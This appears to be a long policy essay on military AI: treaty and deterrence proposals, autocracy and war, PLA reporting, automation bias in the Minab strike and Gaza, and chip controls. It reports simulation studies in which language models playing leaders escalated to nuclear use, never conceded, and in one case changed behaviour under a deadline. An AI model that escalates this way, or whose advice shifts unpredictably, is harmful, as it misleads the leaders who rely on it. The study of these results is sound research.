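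This procedure has a serious flaw. The treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, must approve each challenge inspection unanimously, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, lets an inspection proceed unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for the veto by relying on each country's spies and on whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect and offer asylum.

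A limit on computing would also become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need fewer than 10²² within five years (3⁵ = 243), and anyone could train it without approval. The draft therefore bans or controls research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Members would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the cap effective.

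### Countries that refuse or leave

Non-members would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They might still be able to rent supervised chips in member countries, although members could ban that too. If a country still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and appeal to the UN Security Council.

As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These could also target a member that cheated. The draft forbids using them as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack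 it if it resumed the work.

Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many international lawyers would object that self-defence requires an armed attack, or at least an imminent one, and that training a model is neither.

The treaty therefore relies, as a last resort, on much the same threat as MAIM. Its advantage is that governments would know the limits in advance and could try other steps before using force. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to such an agreement, since wary rivals would accept a halt only if they could detect and stop cheating.

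Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was ready to sign an agreement in 2025, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify doing so. This argument will persuade only governments that believe the estimate.

A newer problem is that the draft mainly restricts training. It said in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so people could safely keep running them. It added that if models could do much of the research themselves, a treaty would also have to control what people used them for, which is harder to monitor. The British institute's warning suggests that models are now much closer to that point. A treaty with the 2025 limits might not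 stop capable models from looking for better training methods inside approved data centres.

### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a much milder agreement, the Manchester Compact. He wants the G20, whose members include China, Russia and the United States, to adopt it at a summit in Manchester on November 27–28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

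10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how well they manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

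Under the Compact, as under the treaty, rivals would cooperate and accept outside checks. But Burnham's outline contains no cap on training, no chip restrictions and no penalties, so it could not stop a government determined to race. It also includes no threats. Its incident reports and expert checks could make sabotage less likely by preventing false alarms, if rival governments saw and believed the results. The outline doesn't specify whether they would, or whether any of it applies to armed forces.

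Amodei's proposed waiting period for powerful new models is narrower and more definite. It targets the same self-improvement that would trigger sabotage under MAIM, but it would apply only to American companies.

Burnham will struggle to win over Washington. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Burnham, by contrast, said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, which would be awkward to propose to Xi, whose government is not democratically elected.

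### What the designs do about concentrated control

MAIM would restrain rulers even where no court or parliament at home could object, because a president or party leader who tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would face sabotage from abroad. The same threat would apply to a company executive with a secretly loyal AI, because a rival would attack the project whoever controlled it.

Deterring the most advanced AI through threats of sabotage would do little about the power rulers already have. Xi Jinping could run a large drone force with today's AI without crossing the red line that would trigger an attack. Sabotage also has to be secret and quick, so the decision would fall to the few people who already hold command authority. An American president could order a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre long before Congress debated it. Countries without strong intelligence services,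 cyber forces or missiles would have no say.

The treaty would formally privilege the United States and China. A Brazilian university wanting to train a model with 10²³ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The Council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent, and Russia would not have a seat at first. The United States and China would restrain each other, since an American company would need Chinese approval for the same training run. But nothing in the draft requires either government to share its authority at home, so in practice Trump and Xi could personally hold the Council's vetoes.

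Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that without such powers, between one and ten people might control superintelligence with very little public oversight, which would be worse. They would limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, using them transparently and sharing control among several countries. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close and the treaty would prevent it, but if it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance for a long time in return for much less protection. The asylum offer might help a researcher who escaped from an abusive government, but one still in Beijing would have to rely on the government they had accused for protection.

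The draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, as long as inspectors can still rule out dangerous AI work. Both governments would probably insist on this. Their armed forces could keep using existing models to propose targets, and could probably train, without approval, the small image-recognition models that many drones need.

Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might want to deal with the concentration of power before lifting the ban on superintelligence. The American and Chinese governments would decide when this had been achieved, although they would have the most power to give up.

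## Does rule by a few people make military AI more dangerous?

Much of the case for restraining rivals assumes that a ruler with few checks is more likely to start a war, and that AI would make such a ruler more dangerous. Amodei relies on both ideas, and Current Affairs disputed the first without much data. Political scientists have studied the link between types of government and war for decades, but there is almost no direct evidence of how AI affects it. Recent work on China gives some idea of what happens when a leader who distrusts his officers buys software.

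### Which autocracies start conflicts

*Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, sorts dictatorships by whether regime insiders can punish the leader for a bad decision and whether those insiders are civilians or soldiers. Weeks developed the categories further in a 2014 book, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's page *Jessica Weeks* summarises them.

| | Insiders can punish the leader | Nobody reliably can |
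|---|---|---|
| Civilian regime | Machine (China after Mao) | Boss (Saddam Hussein in Iraq) |
| Military regime | Junta (Argentina, 1976–83) | Strongman (Idi Amin in Uganda) |

Her data run from 1946 to 1999. She classified each regime using specialists' answers to questions such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the top party body merely approved the leader's decisions. She then looked at which governments were first to threaten, display or use force against another country. Most of these disputes never became wars.

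Machines were no more likely than democracies to start a dispute. Juntas, bosses and strongmen started very roughly twice as many disputes as machines, once she allowed for differences such as military power. For a typical pair of countries, though, the chance of a dispute in any one year is well under 1%. Doubling that chance matters over decades and across many neighbours, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular ruler will attack next year.

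Weeks argues that party officials who can remove a leader have a lot to lose from a failed war and tend to be sceptical of starting one. The officers in a junta can also remove a leader, but they are readier to see force as the answer. Under one-man rule, nobody can reliably stop a reckless leader, and the people who reach the top of such regimes have often already found that violence works for them.

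The finding about juntas is the weakest. Officers tend to take power in countries that already face threats to their territory, and the link between military rule and starting conflicts disappears when researchers account for those threats. In some comparisons, civilian dictatorships are more aggressive than military ones. The finding about one-man rule also has problems. A leader who expects a war may gather power to fight it, so the war would partly explain the dictatorship. Specialists may also be quicker to describe Saddam as unchecked because they know he invaded Kuwait.

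Still, the study suggests that worrying about all autocracies is too broad. Regimes whose ruling party can discipline its leader appear about as warlike, on average, as democracies. Matching democracies is a modest standard, since those in the data include the United States, which fought in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf during the period covered. China also invaded Vietnam in 1979, less than three years after Mao died.

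Russia under Putin would probably count as one-man rule. China is harder to classify now. When Weeks's data ended, it was a "machine", a civilian regime in which other elites can hold the leader to account. But Xi controls the army personally, and only one other member is left on the Central Military Commission. If he has moved China to one-man rule, its record of caution since 1979 is a poorer guide to what it will do next.

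None of the governments in Weeks's data had modern military AI, so her study can't show whether the technology would change the pattern. Her explanation suggests that it might, since insiders can restrain a leader partly because the leader needs them. If software did much of the officers' work, a party-run state might start to behave like a one-man regime even though its constitution and committees stayed the same.

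### Soldiers who might disobey

Michael Horowitz, who ran a Pentagon policy office for emerging technology until 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that autocrats have a special reason to like automation because they distrust their populations and often their armed forces. A fighter squadron needs pilots, and a pilot with an armed aircraft can use it to attack the ruler. A few loyalists in a central command post could run a much larger force of robots. If nuclear forces were automated, fewer people would be in a position to refuse a launch order.

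*Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, proposed studying how authoritarian governments might use autonomous weapons against their own people and to stay in power. Most of the debate at the time was about war. Forethought's report on coups later described how a small group might exploit the same technology.

Horowitz also gives a counterargument, that autocracies may be sceptical of AI at first because a ruler who wants to control every use of force will be reluctant to hand decisions to a machine. But he expects rulers' distrust of people to outweigh this reluctance over time.

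Chinese practice provides some evidence for both sides. According to The Washington Times (2025), Larry Wortzel, a former American military attaché in Beijing, thinks the PLA's political commissars will hinder its use of military AI. They share authority with commanders, which slows decisions, while AI systems increasingly require fast responses by units acting on their own. Bresnick similarly warns in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralised decision-making may limit how much the PLA benefits from command-support software.

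The disagreement is narrower than it looks because "automation" covers two different things. It can mean a drone that picks its own targets, which takes a decision away from headquarters, or a system that lets headquarters fly 80 drones directly, which takes decisions away from captains. An insecure ruler has good reason to want the second kind and may fear the first. The Soviet leaders who built Perimeter seem to have felt both pressures, since they wanted retaliation to work without them but did not want a machine to order it.

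Many autocrats protect themselves by keeping several armed forces that watch one another. A single robot army run from one building would undo that arrangement, and whoever controlled the building or wrote the army's software would be a new threat to the ruler. Horowitz notes that Leninist states such as China tend not to set their forces against one another, and he expects them to be even more inclined to centralise.

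There is little evidence on any of this. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) may be the nearest test. It tracks which countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Up to 2010, the type of government made no significant difference to whether a country pursued them. After that, non-democracies became more likely to get them, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute to China starting to export them. If distrust of soldiers were a strong motive, non-democracies should have been more likely to pursue drones in the earlier period too. But most armed drones have a human pilot on the ground who can still refuse an order, so they are much less useful to an insecure ruler than Horowitz's robot units would be.

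Leaders also have reasons to automate besides fear of disloyal troops. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) considers a threat to use nuclear weapons that would be suicidal to carry out. An enemy may doubt that a human would go through with it. A computer can be programmed to launch even when launching is irrational, so automating the launch could make the threat more believable, for a democracy as well as a dictatorship. Horowitz himself gives more weight to whether a country trusts its nuclear weapons to survive a first strike than to how it is governed. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be tempted by automatic systems because it fears losing its arsenal in the first hour of a war. On that view, an American threat to a rival's missiles could do more to encourage dangerous automation than the rival's form of government.

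### What the PLA's newspaper says about commanders

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul applied the distrust argument to China in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). They wrote that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and that the PLA "may be tempted" to use command-support software as an alternative to "its weak, inexperienced officer corps". They based this on the procurement requests they had studied at CSET.

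Jaehwan Lim, a specialist in Chinese elite politics, tested the idea against what the PLA publishes. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim 2026) starts from more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or party control, and Lim searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as defending the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision, or responsibility for it, with wording such as "the commander decides". Nobody sorted the articles by hand, and Lim did not use an automated classifier.

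The number of such articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, mostly because the paper published far more about AI. Articles mentioning AI or uncrewed systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share that defended the commander's final say rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Lim's main claim, that enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out this message, still holds. The articles have also consistently held since 2018 that software may sort data and draft options, but only a human can bear responsibility for a war.

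Lim found that articles making this case discussed battlefields and the chain of command over 20 times as often as party control. That could mean officers are defending their profession against both algorithms and politicians. Lim warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because in the PLA a professional argument can also serve a political purpose.

Lim concludes that almost nothing in the newspaper supports replacing commanders with AI, and that if it is happening, someone is imposing it against the institution's stated position. The second conclusion is doubtful because the newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs and nothing appears in it without approval, so it is weak evidence that the army disagrees with its leader. The two studies also contradict each other less than Lim suggests. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul wrote only that the PLA may be tempted to replace commanders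 with AI, and a commander can formally keep the final decision while relying on software for everything that goes into it.

Lim acknowledges some of the method's limits. Keyword counts measure how often the paper frames an issue in a certain way, but they don't involve a close reading of each article and can't reveal what officers privately think.

### False reports and the software they feed

Lim's more important finding concerns a problem the newspaper does not mention. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong motive to report that everything is going well. If the PLA then feeds those reports into software, the software's output will be just as optimistic, and it may seem more trustworthy than the same claims from a nervous officer.

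The PLA Daily covers both AI's dependence on good data and the problem of false reporting. About 340 articles link AI to the quality of its data, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some are quite sophisticated, such as one warning that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. The phrase "data fabrication" appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the next six months, while terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. Well over a hundred articles discuss both AI and data integrity, but Lim found none that connected the fear created by purges to the data that military AI depends on. Searches with several other sets of terms found only articles about civilian statistical fraud, enemy tampering and technical flaws.

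The silence has two possible explanations, and Lim doesn't claim to know which is right. Officers may not have noticed the problem, or they may see it but be unable to print it because that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. A keyword search could also miss an author who made the point indirectly, as people under censorship often do. Lim argues that even on the more innocent explanation, an army that can't discuss a problem in its own newspaper will find it harder to correct.

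Chinese experts do admit to some data problems elsewhere. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. The experts worried about how the PLA collects and manages data, weak testing, and untrustworthy systems hitting friendly forces or escalating a war. Bresnick cautions that self-censorship may have shaped what they wrote.

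The leadership knows that units lie. Lim points to disciplinary rules from late 2025, in which the commission told units not to fake their readiness for war or invent results from exercises. But Lim goes too far in writing that every inflated report "becomes training data", because no public evidence shows which records the PLA uses to train its models. Nouwens (2025) writes in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can even accurately measure how far AI has spread through the PLA's forces.

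If false reports do reach the software, they will affect some tools much more than others. Suppose a brigade has 100 amphibious vehicles and 60 of them run, but its commander reports 95 because he is afraid of losing his job. A planning tool that relies on his report will allocate fuel, ammunition and ferries for 95 vehicles, and its output will lead headquarters to expect that the brigade can land in one wave. Similar errors in a dozen brigades would produce a plan that depends on hundreds of vehicles that don't run, and better software couldn't fix it without an independent count of working vehicles.

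A program that finds ships in satellite images learns from pictures of ships. The frightened commander's false report hardly affects it, because he can't change what an American destroyer looks like from space. Lim also puts computer vision and undersea tracking in this safer group. But targeting systems can still be given false data, because people label many of the training images, units may exaggerate how well a system did in a trial, and crews have long claimed hits they didn't make.

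This difference could matter a lot in a crisis over Taiwan. Xi might have missiles that hit their targets but a badly mistaken idea of whether the landing force was ready, and that idea would inform his decision to start a war. Something like this has happened without AI. A month into the invasion of Ukraine, American officials said Putin's advisers had been too afraid to tell him how badly it was going. Alternatively, a leader who knows that his officers lie may discount all good news and become more cautious. Lim's study can't show which way Xi would respond.

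### The same failures in democracies

Armies can produce false data even without a purge. During the Vietnam War, American advisers graded the security of thousands of villages each month, and from 1967 a computer turned their grades into maps and charts for Washington. The advisers were under pressure to show progress, and critics came to see the results as far too optimistic. In a survey published in 1977, most of the American generals who answered said that units had often inflated their counts of enemy dead.

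The habit continued after the war. In 2015 Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College described officers who routinely certified training their soldiers had never done, partly because the army required more training than anyone had time for. A readiness tool built on those certificates would have had much the same flaw as a Chinese one. *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, ChinaTalk's interview with Horowitz, who had helped write American policy, places the real risk of military AI less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much.

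Democratic checks also do not reliably keep bad information out of a decision for war. In August 1964 Congress authorised force in Vietnam after reports of two attacks on American ships, the second of which almost certainly never happened. The strike on the school in Minab was also an American mistake, apparently based on outdated maps.

Voters' dislike of casualties restrains democracies more than dictatorships, and AI may also weaken that restraint. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons reduces a country's own casualties in an offensive war and therefore makes the war less damaging politically. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century*, a survey of research on armed drones, similarly finds that with no pilot at risk, some states,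 "especially democracies", become more likely to carry out targeted attacks on suspected militants. An autocrat who never had to worry much about casualties gains less from this.

Democracies' strongest advantage here is that they are better able to find out when something has gone wrong. Reporters challenged the official figures from Vietnam during the war, and Wong and Gerras published their findings through the army's own college, which no Chinese officer could do with a study of Xi's purges. But correction can take years. The United States had been fighting in Vietnam for a long time before most Americans stopped believing the official figures.

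## Does a human who approves an AI recommendation control the decision?

Promises of human control, including those in draft treaties and in the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen, rest on the assumption that a person who approves a machine's recommendation has made the decision. Whether they have depends on what they do before approving. If the software makes no mistakes on a given day, an officer who studies every target and one who accepts every recommendation will leave identical records.

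### People who follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People may follow its wrong advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, partly because the software misidentified the planes and the crews were used to leaving it on its automatic settings.

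People also sometimes wrongly reject a system's output, a mistake called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

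*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of military aircraft and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the plane hidden. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

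Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. People were also more likely to switch in harder rounds, and less likely if they had done well during practice.

But many participants had good reason to take advice and change their answers, since they averaged only 2.65 correct out of five during practice, barely better than guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who is misled by it.

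In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the original survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it into a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These rates understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the AI was wrong in only about half of the rounds. When it was wrong, Kahn and her colleagues estimate that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%.

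The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but being told this barely changed how often the comparison group switched. This is encouraging because an officer should trust a well-tested system more. The cadets were better at recognising planes to begin with, but their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

Both groups seemed to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably misleading because, judging by the totals, it seems to include many rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

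The cadets volunteered for a 12-minute exercise in return for a little course credit, so the results may not apply to tired officers in a war. The test also measured only whether people followed wrong advice, so it could not show whether they would miss a problem that the machine failed to point out, as reportedly happened before the deadliest American mistake of the Iran war.

### The strike on Minab

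On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children by one count and 120 by another. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

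The United States has still not given an official account of the strike. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to O'Connor.

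In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said American forces had not done everything feasible to check that the school was a military target. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would require.

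Most of what the public knows about AI's part in the strike comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg for an investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore went into Maven labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

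The officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%, leaving Central Command with one specialist instead of ten, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. If this account is right, some staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the target had passed a check.

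Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Both Palantir and the officials could be right, since software can work as designed while its users believe it does more. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already found some.

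*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that nothing public shows an AI system chose the school by itself. Former military officials have blamed the people who failed to update the data. Militaries have made such mistakes without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had picked the wrong building and the databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its old address.

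Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks AI could speed up that kind of error if it simply copies the way armies already work. At Minab, Maven may have moved an old mistake through the process faster, with fewer people likely to notice it.

### How long each target gets

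The 1,000 or more targets of the war's first day averaged one every 86 seconds, and NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* counts around 900 strikes in the first 12 hours alone, or one every 48 seconds. Neither interval is the time an officer had to review a target, because several people can work at once and can start before the war does. A better estimate is:

review time per target = (reviewers × hours each works) ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

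If 50 analysts had each spent 36 hours checking the first 1,000 targets, with one analyst per target, each target would have had 1.8 hours of attention. At the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell of 20 people who did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to check each one.

Nobody has published how many reviewers worked on the Iran campaign or when they started, so the pace of the strikes cannot show how carefully they worked. The officials' account is more useful. They said the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

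Seventy-two seconds may be enough for a reviewer to see that a picture shows a missile launcher, but probably not to find older satellite images of a compound and notice that part of it has become a school. Unlike a launcher, the school could not move, so only the schedule of the attack made approving that target urgent.

An officer who approves targets one at a time, however carefully, also has no control over the larger judgment about whether hitting all of them will win the war. By July Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, yet Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory.

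### The ship that American forces did not board

That spring, possibly a few weeks into the war, an analyst at US Special Operations Command put information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to a CNN investigation summarised in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

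Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. One source said the report had "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, but boarding a Chinese ship on false evidence would have been a serious provocation.

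People were involved at every stage, so the operation would have satisfied Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding. But their involvement did little good until someone went back to the underlying intelligence. The report's format probably made officers less likely to do so, because they are used to trusting documents in that format.

### Gaza

The most heated argument about human approval concerns Israel's use of two AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, in its war in Gaza. Gospel mainly proposes buildings to attack, while Lavender helps identify people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer described spending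 about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. But Kahn and her colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

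Even on that account, the officer reviewing a name might not have made the most important decision. Suppose a system scores each person out of 100, and a commander lowers the score needed for the target list from 90 to 70. That change might add thousands of names before anyone reviews them. Whoever sets the cutoff has more control over who dies than most of the people who approve the strikes. The public cannot tell which account is closer to the truth without the army's approval records.

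### Language models in simulated crises

Software that finds targets affects one strike at a time, but a language model that advises a president could affect whether a war starts. Researchers have begun to study this by having models run simulated governments. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), all five models tested tended to escalate, often unpredictably.

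In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated a crisis between two rival nuclear powers, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move first. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed the change only to that model.

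| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing. After nuclear threats and attacks, opponents reduced their aggression only 25% of the time.

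GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. In two of these games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would show restraint on the last turn because it had done so until then.

There are good reasons to doubt that models would give real leaders the same advice. Payne's models were playing a game with a winner, in which restraint often lost, and their choices harmed no one. They were also told to play leaders with particular personalities, one of them unpredictable, whereas a staff officer would more likely ask a model to compare options. No group of people played the same 21 games, so the results can't show whether the models were more aggressive than humans would have been. Each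 deadline also came with a different story, so the deadline's effect is hard to isolate, as Payne acknowledges. Companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, it found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, which makes it hard to predict from any simulation what a model would advise in a real crisis. It also means that a general who wanted to attack might get a model to agree by describing the situation in a certain way, then present its answer to the president as a second opinion.

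GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is worrying for a similar reason. Users would have come to trust an adviser that had recommended restraint for months, and if its advice changed in the last hour of a crisis, they would have little time to find out why.

### When approval gives control

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov controlled what happened next because he had just enough time, evidence that did not come from the satellites, and the ability to reject the warning.

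How long an officer can spend reviewing a recommendation depends on the target. A crew defending a ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and everyone on board could die if the review takes longer. There is time for a longer review when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. An army that allows one minute for both decisions is choosing to accept more mistakes about buildings.

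Extra review time helps little if everyone consults the same record. Suppose 20 targets on a list are really schools or homes, and two reviewers each catch 80% of such errors using separate evidence. On average, fewer than one of the 20 would get past both (20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8). If both reviewers read only the same wrong database entries, all 20 could get through.

Better software may make people less likely to look for other evidence. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Military Times, so its users often have reason to check its results. Research summarised by Kahn and her colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. An army could keep its reviewers alert by secretly adding false targets during training and counting how many they catch, as airports do with images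 of fake weapons in baggage scans.

Officers also need to be able to reject a recommended strike without ruining their careers. Hegseth's rule for counter-drone reviews requires officials to explain a rejection in writing. If a targeting cell copied that rule, an officer could approve a strike with one click but would have to justify a refusal in writing and perhaps argue with a general. In Russia, an officer who refused might go to prison.

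Trump, Xi and Putin can reject any AI recommendation, but none of them can personally check the satellite images behind it. The officer at the screen may be able to see that a target is wrong but have no power to stop the strike.

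## What the chip controls have done to rivals' military AI

A government can try to limit the computing power behind the software a rival's officers use, though it can do little about how carefully they check their targets. American chip controls have left China with far fewer advanced chips than its companies want, and have probably helped keep its best AI models several months behind. There is much less evidence that the controls have weakened China's or Russia's armed forces.

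### What China makes and what it gets from abroad

Chips differ so much that researchers usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of calculation. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times as much. It estimates that Google's own chips added another 2 million in the third quarter alone.

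Huawei's newest chip calculates about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to a processor fast enough to keep it working. Epoch expects only 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips to use Chinese-made memory of this kind. Another 750,000 will use a slower type, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. The United States and its allies refuse to sell China this memory or the machines for making denser chips, so Huawei's low output is the clearest effect of the controls.

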